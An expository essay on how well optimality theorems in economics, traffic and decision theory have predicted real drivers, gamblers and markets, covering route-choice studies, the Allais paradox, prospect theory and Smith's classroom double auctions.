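# How well theorems about optimal behavior have predicted real people, animals, markets and algorithms

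## How can a theorem be a prediction about the real world?

An optimality theorem is a proved statement about what the best behavior is, or what no behavior can achieve, given stated premises. Some of these theorems describe how a perfectly consistent gambler would choose, or when a foraging animal should leave a dwindling patch of food. Others concern voting rules that cannot exist, or the hardest inputs a computer program could receive. Since the middle of the twentieth century, economists, biologists, political scientists and computer scientists have used such theorems to predict the behavior of real shoppers, birds, electorates and software. The proofs are sound, but only observation can show whether the predictions are correct.

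The question matters for artificial intelligence because researchers forecast how future AI systems will behave partly by using theorems about what any sufficiently capable agent would do. Nobody can observe those systems yet, so one of the few ways to check the forecasts is to see how well similar theorems have predicted the behavior of people, animals, markets and programs.

### From proof to forecast

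Albert Einstein argued in his 1921 lecture *Geometry and Experience* that mathematical statements are certain only to the extent that they don't describe reality. In axiomatic geometry, "point" and "straight line" stand for anything that obeys the axioms. A surveyor can use geometry only if someone adds a claim about physical objects, such as that real solid bodies behave like those in Euclid's geometry. Einstein called the combination "practical geometry" and, as the Mathematical Association of America explains, treated the added claim as a scientific premise that experiments could test.

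To predict something about the real world, an optimality theorem also needs a bridging assumption, which is a separate claim that some real system meets the theorem's premises closely enough. Together, the theorem and this assumption give a forecast that somebody can check.

We can model a town as a set of junctions joined by streets, each with a fixed travel time. One theorem that follows from these premises is that every stretch of a quickest route is itself a quickest route between its two ends. If there were a faster way between two junctions on the route, using it would shorten the whole trip, so the original route would not be the quickest. For example, if the quickest way from Anna's house to the station runs past the town hall, the first part of it is a quickest way from her house to the town hall.

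That much is certain, but it doesn't describe how Anna drives. To predict her route, we have to assume that she wants to save time, knows how long each street takes, and succeeds in picking the fastest route, and that the times stay the same from day to day. Then she should take the same streets to the town hall whether or not she is going on to the station, unless two routes are equally fast. A tracking device in her car could show whether she does.

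If Anna doesn't do what the theorem predicts, the proof still holds, so at least one of the premises must be untrue of her, though the failure alone doesn't show which. Economists sometimes use a theorem this way, to infer from a failed prediction that an assumption is false. *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey's no-trade theorem, which shows that new information alone cannot lead people to trade if, among other conditions, their rationality is common knowledge. People trade in real markets all day. Gilboa and colleagues take this as a sign that the standard assumptions of economics are probably too strong, rather than as a flaw in the theorem.

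### What happens on real roads

Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, tested the quickest-route assumption on a large scale by putting GPS devices in the cars of Minneapolis–St. Paul residents and comparing the streets they drove with the quickest route between the same endpoints. About 34% of all trips followed the quickest route exactly. For commutes, which tend to be longer, the figure was 13.5%. Even the 34% overstates how well the assumption works, because many short trips have only one sensible route. Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026), in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, give a higher range of 40 to 60% as usual in the literature. The figure depends partly on how strictly researchers define a match. When Zhu and Levinson allowed differences of up to 10% of the route, theirs rose from 34%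 to about 40%.

The same drivers look much better when measured by time. On about half of the trips, they took less than 30 seconds longer than the quickest route would have, and on almost 90% they took less than five minutes longer. Five minutes is about a fifth of the average commute in that area. But whether Anna meets the premises "closely enough" depends on what the forecast is for. These drivers are close enough for a planner who wants the average length of a journey, but not for one who wants to know which cars will use a particular side street.

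Drivers may stray from the fastest route because they want something besides speed. Zhu and Levinson list tolls, stops, traffic lights, reliability and scenery among the things drivers cared about in earlier studies, and some apparent detours may be parents dropping off children. Asking drivers about their goals does not settle the question. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes* (2019) cites a web survey in which drivers named the fastest route as their main consideration, yet 49.1% picked the fuel-efficient route when they had to choose a way home on a prototype navigation screen.

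Another possibility is that people want the quickest route but have never found it. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) tested this using a London Underground strike in February 2014, which closed 171 of 270 stations for at least part of two days and forced many commuters to improvise. They looked at people who had made the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. By the end of the week after it, the share who had switched to a different journey was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had left their usual route during the strike than among those who had not. (Other ways of identifying who was affected gave between 1.2 and 2.8 points.) The old routes were open again, so the switchers had presumably found better ones that were already available before the strike. The effect was stronger where the Underground map distorts distances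 more, which suggests that poor information was a cause.

After a failure like this, we can revise the bridging assumption. Anna may have taken the route she perceived as quickest, or the one that was best by some private measure. Kim and colleagues build a model of drivers in Seoul on that principle, which is reasonable but needs limits. If each street has a weight for how much the driver wants to avoid it, the best route is the one with the lowest total weight. Any route that never crosses the same junction twice can then be made the best one by giving its streets low weights and every other street a high one. Kim and colleagues point out that many different sets of weights produce the same path, so they penalize weights that stray far from measured travel times and test the model on trips that they held back from the fitting. Limits of this kind have to be set before the data come in,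 because otherwise no behavior could count against the theory.

### Five kinds of theorem

*Representation theorems* show that if choices meet certain conditions, called axioms, the chooser can be described as maximizing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the simplest case, with a finite list of options. Suppose a person can compare any two options, and the comparisons are transitive, meaning that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Then each option can be given a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the option with the higher number. The proof amounts to ordering the options from worst to best and numbering them in that order. Further axioms about gambles lead to expected utility, the sum of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.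 A representation theorem would lead us to expect that a driver who prefers the bridge to the ring road and the ring road to the high street also prefers the bridge to the high street. It doesn't specify what the driver cares about. For that reason, as Gilboa and colleagues note, nobody can refute expected utility maximization until someone has specified what the outcomes are and what may enter the utility function.

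*Optimum conditions* give a property that the best option must have, such as the rule about stretches of a quickest route. Many others have the form "continue until the gain from a little more no longer exceeds the loss." An outsider can use these to calculate in advance the value at which to expect the behavior.

*Equilibrium results* apply when there are many choosers and each one's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose 1,500 drivers cross town every morning. The ring road takes 20 minutes however many use it, and the bridge takes 10 minutes plus one more for every 100 drivers on it. Drivers switch to the bridge when fewer than 1,000 use it, because it is faster, and some leave it when more than 1,000 do. At 1,000, both routes take 20 minutes and nobody gains by switching. Traffic engineers call this state user equilibrium. The general prediction is that behavior will settle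 into a pattern in which no one can do better by changing their choice alone.

*Impossibility results* rule things out. Kenneth Arrow proved that if a method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking meets certain conditions, it must make one person a dictator. We should therefore expect every democratic voting method to break at least one of the conditions, but the proof doesn't show how often the violation will appear in real elections or how much harm it will do.

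The remaining kind concerns *the performance of algorithms*, either on the hardest inputs or on average over a stated collection of inputs. For example, a program that guarantees the quickest route on every possible map must, on some maps, examine every street, because any street it skipped could be the shortcut. This worst-case theorem suggests that the program will be slow on some maps, but it doesn't show whether any real town resembles them. Average-case results have a similar gap, since the average may cover inputs that rarely occur in practice.

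### Advice, description and benchmark

People put the same theorem to quite different uses, and the mathematics does not reveal which one they have in mind. Gilboa and colleagues compare an economic model to an architect's miniature of a town square, which may show a square that exists or propose one that does not. (It may also just test whether the buildings would fit.)

Used as advice, a theorem can show Anna how to reach the station sooner, and it isn't bad advice just because she ignores it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* likewise argues that expected utility theory's wrong predictions about people's decisions do not settle how people ought to decide.

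Used as a description, the theorem is a claim about what Anna actually does. On the as-if reading, a system can behave in line with a theorem without computing or intending it. Anna may have copied her neighbor's route years ago and never thought about it since. Economists have long argued over whether false premises matter when the forecasts are right. The as-if reading doesn't settle what happens when conditions change. A driver who calculates and a driver who follows a habit behave the same way on an ordinary day, but they may choose different routes when the bridge closes.

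A theorem can also serve as a benchmark for measuring how far behavior departs from it. In the bridge and ring road example, the 1,500 drivers at equilibrium spend a total of 30,000 minutes on the road. If only 500 took the bridge, they would need 15 minutes each, the other 1,000 would still need 20, and the total would drop to 27,500. Selfish choice therefore adds about 9% to the total driving time, an increase researchers call the price of anarchy. The calculation is useful even if nobody expects drivers to divide themselves in the better way.

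A failed prediction counts against a theorem as a description of behavior, but not as advice or a benchmark, so it is easy to fall back on those uses. Gilboa and colleagues observe that a model that fails to describe behavior can still be used as a recommendation. This is fine as long as nobody then goes back to using the recommendation as evidence of what people will do.

### Exact values and directions

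A point prediction gives an exact value: 1,000 drivers on the bridge. A directional prediction gives only the way behavior moves when a condition changes. If roadworks add two minutes to the bridge, fewer people will use it. (In the example the new equilibrium is 800.)

A theorem can correctly predict the direction of a change even when its premises are quite inaccurate. Suppose each driver adds a personal penalty to every route, such as a few minutes for an ugly street or a nasty junction. An analyst would need to know all those penalties to predict who takes the bridge, but would only need to know that they stay the same to predict how a delay on the bridge affects a driver's choice. If the other routes are unchanged, the delay cannot make the bridge more attractive. However, a correct prediction of this kind is weaker evidence for the theorem's premises, because almost any theory of driving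 implies that a slower road loses traffic, including one in which people don't optimize and just switch routes when they get annoyed.

A theorem's accuracy also depends on whether it is used to predict individual choices or totals, because errors about individuals can cancel out when added up. *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium* (Yildirimoglu and Kahraman, 2018) compared taxi routes in Shenzhen with those that user equilibrium would imply. Only about 28% matched exactly, and a naive model that treats every road as empty did equally well. But traffic loads across the whole network corresponded to the equilibrium pattern to a significant degree.

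A directional forecast is most informative when it contradicts common sense. Suppose 2,000 drivers cross a town by either of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 25 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. One route begins with its narrow road and the other ends with it. The drivers split evenly, so every trip takes 35 minutes. Then a short link opens that takes practically no time and lets drivers use both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. A narrow road never takes more than 20 minutes, so every driver switches, and every trip now takes 40 minutes. This is Braess's paradox. A planner who saw it happen would learn more than one who saw a slow road lose traffic, because most people would already expect the latter.

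Whether a real town would behave this way depends on how close its traffic is to equilibrium, which can change. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) cites data suggesting that drivers give travel time more weight when they use routing apps, which would bring traffic closer to the theorem's premises. It also reports cases of "overreaction," in which too many drivers respond to the same information.

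## Do people choose as expected utility theory says?

The expected utility theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947, is probably the representation theorem that researchers have tested most on people. It concerns lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. A bet on a fair coin is a lottery, and so is a guaranteed $50, which has only one possible outcome.

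The theorem has four axioms. In them, L ≽ M means that a person finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M, L ≻ M means that she finds L strictly better, and L ~ M means that she is indifferent. The lottery pL + (1 − p)N gives her L with probability p and N otherwise.

- *Completeness:* she can compare any two lotteries. Either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
- *Transitivity:* if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
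- *Continuity:* nothing is so good or so bad that probabilities stop mattering. If L ≻ M ≻ N, then pL + (1 − p)N ~ M for some p strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Independence:* mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which is better. L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every p above 0.

If her preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u that gives each outcome a number such that she prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … . Conversely, anyone who chooses this way satisfies the axioms. Her preferences determine u except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

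The axioms can also be used to measure utility. Let $5 million have a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0. If Anna is indifferent between $1 million for sure and a 95% chance of $5 million, her utility for $1 million is 0.95. If she obeys the axioms, that number is enough to predict all her choices among lotteries over these three outcomes.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais proposed a pair of choices on which he expected sensible people to break the rule. In dollars instead of his francs, they are:

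- **A:** $1 million for sure, or **B:** an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- **C:** an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing, or **D:** a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people take A over B because they don't want to risk getting nothing. They also take D over C, because 10% and 11% feel about the same and $5 million is a lot more than $1 million. But Anna should choose A and C, because with her utility of 0.95 for $1 million, A is worth 0.95 and B 0.9455, while C is worth 0.1045 and D 0.10.

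No other utility function makes the common pattern work either. Preferring A to B means that

u(1m) > 0.89u(1m) + 0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring D to C means that

0.10u(5m) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1m) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1m).

These contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. The culprit is independence, which is easier to see if we imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

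| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| B | nothing | $5m | $1m |
| C | $1m | $1m | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5m | nothing |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they are no reason to favor one option over the other in either pair. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D.

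A defender of the theory could count "nothing" as a different outcome in each choice, since getting nothing hurts more after turning down a sure million than when it was likely anyway. If the two outcomes have different utilities, the contradiction disappears. But this revises the bridging assumption after seeing people's answers, much like choosing street weights to fit whatever route a driver took.

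### What people chose

In their 1979 paper *Prospect Theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 72 people about smaller, imaginary sums. Given a choice between 2,400 Israeli pounds for sure and a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, 82% took the sure amount. Removing the 66% chance of 2,400 from both options leaves a 34% chance of 2,400 against a 33% chance of 2,500. Given that choice, 83% preferred the chance of 2,500.

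Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, prospect theory, differs from expected utility theory in two main ways. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point rather than as levels of total wealth, and losses affect them more than equal gains. They also give too much weight to small probabilities and to the difference between near-certainty and certainty. In the 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, a chance p of winning a prize x, and otherwise nothing, is worth w(p)v(x), where v(x) is the value of the prize to the person and w(p) is the weight they give to the probability.

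To apply this to Allais's choices, set the value of nothing to 0, that of $1 million to 1 and that of $5 million to k. A person then prefers A to B if 1 − w(0.99) is greater than w(0.10)(k − 1), and D to C if w(0.10)(k − 1) is greater than w(0.11) − w(0.10). Both can be true as long as the step from 99% to 100% adds more weight than the step from 10% to 11%. Under expected utility each of those steps adds exactly 0.01, which leaves no room between them. In real people the gap can be large. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, gives earlier estimates for the 78% of a Zurich sample who clearly distorted probabilities. Putting those estimates into the weighting formula, the step to certainty adds about 0.14 and the step from 10% to 11% less than 0.01. (Whether such a person shows the Allais pattern still depends on k.)

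Certainty may not be the whole explanation. In laboratory experiments, Stecher and colleagues (2020) found support for a simpler motive, which is that people dislike any chance of receiving nothing. They found little evidence that certainty itself attracts people.

The 1979 findings have held up well. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk*, put 17 of the original 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original study had 64 to 141 people per question, all university students or staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States. Kahneman and Tversky had used 13 contrasts between pairs of questions as evidence against expected utility theory. Twelve of these came out the same way in the replication, though 77% of the effects on individual questions were smaller than in 1979. The weakest finding was the reflection effect, the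 tendency to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses.

Ruggeri and colleagues also counted how many people's answers fitted each theory. Expected utility could account for about 44% and prospect theory for 91%. A pair of choices like Allais's has four possible combinations of answers. Under this way of counting, two fit expected utility and three fit prospect theory, so random answers would fit them 50% and 75% of the time. Expected utility did slightly worse than chance, but its critics had picked the questions to reveal violations, so the 44% doesn't estimate how often people follow the theory in daily life. Prospect theory doesn't describe every individual either, since the number of contrasts on which a person chose as only prospect theory predicts was most often five.

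### When the Allais pattern disappears

The Allais pattern depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-analyzed 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is "a fragile empirical finding." A manuscript version of the review lists each experiment's results. The examples below come from John Conlisk (1989), Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller (2012), and Aurélien Baillon and colleagues (2016). The reverse pattern, choosing B and C, also violates expected utility. Top prizes are in 2010 dollars.

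| Experiment | People | Fit expected utility | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, imaginary $8.8 million | 236 | 50% | 44% | 7% |
| Conlisk, same prizes, lottery in three steps | 212 | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| Conlisk, real $44 | 49 | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, imaginary $5.7 million | 401 | 51% | 34% | 16% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, real $28 | 524 | 74% | 19% | 7% |
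| Baillon and colleagues, real $23 | 155 | 41% | 3% | 56% |

Baillon and colleagues' result shows that choices also depend on how the probability taken from the middle prize is split between the other two outcomes. In Allais's version, going from A to B takes 11 percentage points from the middle prize and gives 10 to the top prize and one to winning nothing. When experimenters split the probability more evenly, the reverse pattern becomes more common. Blavatskyy and colleagues also estimate that the Allais pattern is about 14 percentage points more likely when people see a plain list of probabilities than when they see frequencies or a lottery in stages. It is also more likely when the middle prize is close to the top one, as in Kahneman and Tversky's question.

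Most people obey expected utility theory in many of these experiments, but the results don't vindicate it. Changing a lottery's format without changing its prizes or probabilities should make no difference to an expected utility maximizer, and splitting the probability evenly often replaces one violation with the opposite one.

One standard defense of the theory is that violations are mistakes, such as slips of attention, by people whose preferences obey the axioms. If everyone had such preferences and answered each question wrongly less than half the time, we would expect fewer than half to show the Allais pattern. In a 1993 experiment by Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti, 55% of 186 students showed it, and 3% showed the reverse. Random mistakes are a reasonable explanation for results like Conlisk's with real money, where violations were rare and went both ways, but not for Sopher and Gigliotti's.

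Another defense is that people would choose more carefully if more were at stake. Blavatskyy and colleagues find that Allais choices are about 10 percentage points less common when the money is real, although the margin of error is wide. But among experiments with real money, Allais choices became more common as the prizes grew, by about 11 points for each tenfold increase. The real prizes were mostly under $110 and never above about $1,700, so we can't infer much from them about how people would treat a real million.

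Learning has a mixed record. Michael Birnbaum and colleagues gave the same Allais questions to 54 people four times, and the share with the pattern stayed between 13% and 17%. Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren did better by exposing people to arbitrage, trades that make money out of inconsistent choices. The Allais pattern fell from 61% to 43% in one group of 54. It also fell, from 56% to 38%, in a group that faced only a "cheap talk" version. So correction seems to help more than repetition, but even after it a large minority still broke the rule. (Whether competition removes such behavior from markets is a separate question.)

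### Why small bets are a problem

Many people would turn down a coin toss in which they might lose $100 or gain $110. Expected utility theory usually explains this caution by assuming that each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that this explanation has absurd consequences. If a risk-averse person turns down this bet at every level of wealth, then by the same reasoning she must also turn down a coin toss in which she might lose $1,000 or gain any sum, however large.

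Suppose Anna has just become $110 richer. She still refuses the bet, so the next $110 can't be worth more to her than the last $100 she received. Later dollars are never worth more than earlier ones, so that $100 is worth at most 10/11 of the full $110 she received. Each block of $110 is therefore worth at most 10/11 of the block before it.

If the next $110 above her present wealth is worth one unit of utility to her, everything she could ever gain is worth at most 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units. The first $110 she loses is worth at least 1.1 units, the next at least 1.21, and so on. Nine such losses total $990 and at least about 14.9 units, so losing $1,000 would lower her utility more than any gain could raise it.

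The conclusion barely depends on Anna refusing the small bet at every level of wealth, which some critics rightly say hardly anyone would do. If she would refuse it only until she is $10,000 richer than today, the same arithmetic implies that she would refuse a bet with even chances of losing $1,000 and winning $2 million. A real person who turns down the small bet would surely take that one.

James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied in 2006 that the axioms don't require outcomes to be levels of wealth. If utility depends instead on the gain or loss from each bet, Rabin's argument fails, because Anna's refusals at different levels of wealth no longer constrain a single utility curve. This is correct, and it saves the axioms by replacing the bridging assumption with one much closer to prospect theory. In *Resolving Rabin's Paradox* (2019), Han Bleichrodt and colleagues reported experiments designed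 to separate the possible causes of the refusals. They attributed the refusals to people judging outcomes from a reference point, and found no contribution from the curvature of utility or from probability weighting.

### Do people maximize anything at all?

The Allais choices and Rabin's argument don't settle whether people's choices are consistent with maximizing some utility function, even one that breaks independence. Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman tested this on 1,182 Dutch adults in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014). In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that each had a 50% chance of being the only one to pay out. The cost of putting money in each account changed from round to round.

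Suppose a participant chooses allocation X in one round when Y would have cost only 90% of her budget. In another round she chooses Y when X would have cost 85%. Each choice implies she prefers what she picked, so the two conflict. The usual consistency score is the fraction to which all budgets must shrink before the conflicts vanish, so a score of 1 means there were none. Her score is 0.90, because below that level she could not have afforded Y when she chose X. The average was 0.88, so the typical participant was not fully consistent but came fairly close.

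A high score is impressive only if random choices would score much lower. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) explains that researchers therefore compare the scores of real subjects with those of randomly generated choices. Strange behavior can also score highly. Someone is perfectly consistent if she always puts everything in the left-hand account, even when the right-hand account is cheaper and would give her an equal chance of more money.

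People whose consistency scores were one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19% more household wealth, and the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for a range of other differences between households. This suggests that the test measures a real skill at making decisions, although it doesn't prove that consistency made anyone richer. Consistency also varies between people, so we can't say that humans as a group either satisfy or violate the axioms.

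### Scoring a theory

Experiments like Allais's show that a theory fails, but not how badly. Raw accuracy isn't a good measure either. Someone who predicts the direction of stock prices correctly 55% of the time is doing brilliantly, while an astronomer with the same record would be hopeless. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, propose measuring a theory against the best prediction that anyone could make from the same information. Their measure, the explained share, is

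(error of a naive rule − error of the theory) ÷ (error of the naive rule − error of the best predictor).

(They call it "completeness," which is unrelated to the axiom of that name.) They applied it to 179 students in Zurich who had stated the sure amount they considered equivalent to each of 50 lotteries, half involving gains and half losses. With so many answers per lottery, the best predictor is a lookup table of the average answer that other people gave to the same lottery. The naive rule predicted each lottery's expected value, its average payout. The average squared error was 103.81 for the naive rule, 99.67 for expected utility, 67.38 for cumulative prospect theory and 65.58 for the lookup table. The lookup table therefore reduced the naive rule's error by 38.23 and expected utility reduced it by 4.14, so expected utility's explained share is 11%. Prospect theory's is 95%.

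These figures depend on the choice of naive rule. Einsiedler scored the same students' answers about gains against a cruder rule, which ignores the probabilities and predicts the midpoint between the two prizes. For a 95% chance of 20 francs, it predicts 10 francs, while the expected value is 19 and the students' average answer was 15.16.

| Theory | Explained share, gains and losses, against expected value | Explained share, gains only, against the midpoint |
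|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0% | 49% |
| Expected utility | 11% | 62% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 95% | 97% |

Expected utility scores much higher in the right-hand column, but most of that score comes from expected value, which the theory includes as a special case. If we use Einsiedler's errors and return to expected value as the naive rule, expected utility's share for gains drops to about 24%. Rabin's argument explains why we should expect this. With prizes this small, a plausible utility function of wealth is almost a straight line, so maximizing expected utility is nearly the same as maximizing expected value.

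All these tests fit a single rule to everybody, which can hide people who do follow the theory. In samples from Zurich and Beijing that Einsiedler uses, about a fifth of participants weighted probabilities almost as expected utility requires.

### What a theory rules out

Prospect theory's 95% would be less impressive if the theory could fit any set of answers. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang pair the explained share with restrictiveness, a measure of how much behavior a theory rules out. They generate many sets of made-up answers, fit the theory to each, and divide the theory's average error by a naive rule's. A score of 0 means the theory can fit anything, and a score near 1 means it fits the made-up answers hardly better than the naive rule.

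Reinhard Selten's older measure is the fraction of possible data sets that a theory fits exactly. Suppose a theory must predict two numbers, each between 0 and 1, so that each possible pair is a point in a square. One theory requires the second number to be higher than the first. Another divides the square into a fine checkerboard and allows only the points in every other square. Each theory fits half of all possible data exactly, but every point is close to one that the checkerboard allows, so the checkerboard rules out very little in practice. On Fudenberg, Gao and Liang's measure, the ordering theory scores about 0.30 and the checkerboard 0.02.

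Cumulative prospect theory does poorly on this test, even though the version tested has only three adjustable numbers. Much of the behavior it rules out is valuing a clearly better lottery less than a worse one, which hardly any theory allows. The 95% on the Zurich data is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. On a related scale, Einsiedler scores prospect theory at 0.14, expected utility at 0.34 and expected value at 0.48.

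But economists consider some versions of prospect theory more plausible than others, because decades of experiments have suggested typical values for its adjustable numbers. When Einsiedler counted these values as part of the theory, prospect theory ruled out more than expected utility did (0.96 versus 0.88) and still predicted better.

Einsiedler's approach is also the fairest test of whether expected utility is a useful approximation, because forecasters usually have to predict people's behavior before seeing any of it. With parameter values drawn at random from the range that earlier studies support, expected utility explained 52% of the predictable variation in answers about gains. Prospect theory's score fell from 97% to 64%, so its advantage shrinks a lot when nobody can tune it to the people in question. However, expected value, a simpler theory with nothing to tune, explained 49%,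 so it is hard to argue that expected utility was a useful approximation for these lotteries.

### Ten thousand gambles

The comparisons above assume particular formulas for utility, so expected utility theory might have done worse only because the formula was wrong. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published an experiment in *Science* that was large enough to test this. They collected people's online choices for nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles and trained neural networks to predict them, constraining some of the networks to follow a particular theory. One network could learn any utility function but had to weight utilities by the true probabilities, as in expected utility theory. Another could also learn any way of weighting the probabilities, as in prospect theory.

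Expected utility theory predicted people's choices less well than prospect theory, even with the best utility function the network could find. A network that could judge a gamble differently depending on the alternative predicted choices better than either theory. Peterson and colleagues then found a simpler model that was nearly as accurate as this network, in which people use different utility and weighting functions for different kinds of problem.

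The success of the less constrained network is a more basic problem for expected utility than the Allais pattern is. Under a representation theorem, each lottery has one value, whatever else is on offer. If people value the same gamble differently when the alternative changes, dropping the independence axiom isn't enough to make the theory describe their choices, because there may be no single ranking for a utility function to represent.

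Theory still helps with prediction, though, even with more data and larger networks. In 2025 Ori Plonsky and colleagues reported in *Predicting Human Decisions with Behavioural Theories and Machine Learning* that a hybrid model predicted risky choices more accurately than neural networks trained on large amounts of data. The hybrid combines machine learning with a psychological theory in which people add an estimate of each gamble's expected value to their impressions from imagining a few possible results. It also did well in experiments unlike those it was trained on.

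## Do markets and professionals behave as theory predicts when ordinary individuals do not?

People often break the rules of expected utility theory when they choose between lotteries, but they might still behave as theory predicts on a stock exchange or a tennis court. Traders who make bad decisions might lose money until they no longer affect prices, and professionals might decide better because they have years of practice and a lot of money at stake. Researchers have been able to test both ideas because theory gives exact predictions for some markets and sports.

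### A market in a classroom

A market is in competitive equilibrium when, at the going price, buyers want to buy as many units as sellers want to sell. The theory assumes that traders take the price as given and trade whenever it benefits them. It is a theorem that such an equilibrium leaves no gains from trade unused. The theorem doesn't explain how traders who have never seen the equilibrium price find it.

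Vernon Smith (1962) tested this in class in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*. In one market, each of 11 buyers had a card showing the most they could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Each of 11 sellers had a card showing the least they could accept, over the same range. A trader's profit, also imaginary, was the difference between the amount on the card and the price.

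At $2.00, six buyers and six sellers are willing to trade. At $2.25, five buyers and seven sellers are. The theory therefore predicts six trades at $2.00. These trades also produce the largest possible total gain. The gain from any trade is the buyer's card value minus the seller's, whatever price they agree on. It can be split into two parts, the buyer's value minus $2.00 and $2.00 minus the seller's value. The first part is negative for every buyer outside the six, and the second is negative for every seller outside the six, so no other set of trades can gain more than their total of $7.50.

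The cards also allow other outcomes. If the $3.25 buyer had traded with the $3.25 seller, the $3.00 buyer with the $3.00 seller, and so on, there would have been 11 trades and no profit.

Smith's traders used a double auction, which is roughly how most stock exchanges work. Anyone could call out a bid or an offer, or accept one, at any time. Two traders who made a deal dropped out until the next round, when everyone returned with the same card as before. No one knew what was on anyone else's card.

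The average price rose from $1.80 in the first round to $2.03 in the fifth, and the typical distance between prices and the $2.00 equilibrium shrank from 11.8% to 3.5%. In the last round, the six buyers and six sellers who traded were exactly those who should have traded in equilibrium, so the group made the full $7.50 available. Most of Smith's other markets also moved toward equilibrium. In one that stopped short, every seller had a cost of $3.10 and would have made no profit at the equilibrium price. The average price there was still $3.32 after four rounds.

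Teachers have since repeated the exercise many times. Classes using the online platform MobLab played 9,023 rounds of double auctions between 2013 and 2017. On average, prices started a round about 15% above equilibrium and ended it about 2% above. The number of trades was about 10% below the prediction, and students made 81.5% of the possible gains, although most classes played only one or two rounds. These are good results for a theory that predicts exact values with no adjustable numbers. In a separate collection of 243 classroom markets, average prices matched equilibrium only about 5% of the time but were close to it about 70% of the time. When conditions changed, prices moved in the predicted direction about 90% of the time.

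### Traders that bid at random

Smith's results seem to support the theory's picture of people pursuing profit. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested how much the pursuit of profit matters by replacing the people with programs that bid at random. In Smith's market, their procedure would work roughly like this:

1. The program for the buyer with the $3.25 card picks any price between $0 and $3.25. The program for the seller with the $0.75 card picks any price between $0.75 and some ceiling, say $4.00.
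2. A bid stands only if it is higher than the best bid so far, and an offer only if it is lower than the best offer so far.
3. When a bid meets an offer, those two programs trade and drop out.
4. The others keep picking prices at random. They remember nothing and learn nothing.

The only restriction was a budget rule that no program could trade at a loss. With this rule, the markets captured close to 100% of the possible gains.

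A program with the $3.25 card bids above $2.00 about 38% of the time. With a $2.25 card the figure is 11%, and with a card below $2.00 it is zero. The buyers with the most to gain therefore tend to get the goods, and the sellers with low costs tend to sell them. Mistakes also tend to cost little. If the $1.75 buyer gets a unit instead of the $2.25 buyer, the group loses only 50 cents of its $7.50.

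The theory can correctly predict that a double auction will be efficient even when its assumptions about people are completely false. That makes it useful to anyone who only needs that prediction. It also means that efficient markets are weak evidence that traders are rational, just as traffic leaving a slower road is weak evidence that drivers optimize.

The outcome depends heavily on the market's rules, and small changes to them can matter. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the experiment and found that its result depended on every trade cancelling all the other standing bids and offers, a detail that other researchers had overlooked.

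Random bidding predicts some behavior that equilibrium theory gets wrong. In theory, a legal maximum of $2.50 should make no difference if the equilibrium price is $2.00, but Gode and Sunder (2003) note in *Double Auction Dynamics* that such limits do affect prices in the laboratory. Their programs, which traded at random, reproduced many of these effects. A program that can't ask for more than $2.50 makes lower offers on average, which pulls down the price.

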